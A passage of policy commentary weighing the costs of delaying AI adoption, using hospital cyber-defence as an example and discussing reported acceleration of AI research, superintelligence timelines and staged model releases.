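Acemoglu and Lensman count the output that society gives up by waiting but leave out the possibility that the technology protects people from its own misuse. Suppose criminals can download a model that finds flaws in hospital software, and a hospital must gather evidence for six months before it may use a similar model to find and repair them. The criminals will ignore that requirement, so it gives them a six-month advantage.

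A regulator could put defensive tools through a shorter review or allow them under close supervision. Waiving the evidence altogether would be risky, because a tool with access to every system in a hospital could break one of them or give an attacker a new way in. How much evidence to ask for depends on whether it is more dangerous to use a tool that has had less testing or to go without it during a longer review.

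The value of a year's delay also depends on what the labs do during it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That is a long way to extrapolate from one company's benchmarks and redacted evidence. If superintelligence did arrive that soon, though, delaying AI in hospitals would have given society very little time to prepare, because the most consequential work would have continued inside the labs.

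Holding models back can make the change more abrupt. If a lab worked 1.9 times as fast as before and released nothing for a year, its next release would contain almost two years of progress at the old pace. Schools and employers would have had an extra year to prepare, but no experience with the new capabilities. Releasing models in stages, starting with the least dangerous uses, would be closer to the gradual adoption that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend.
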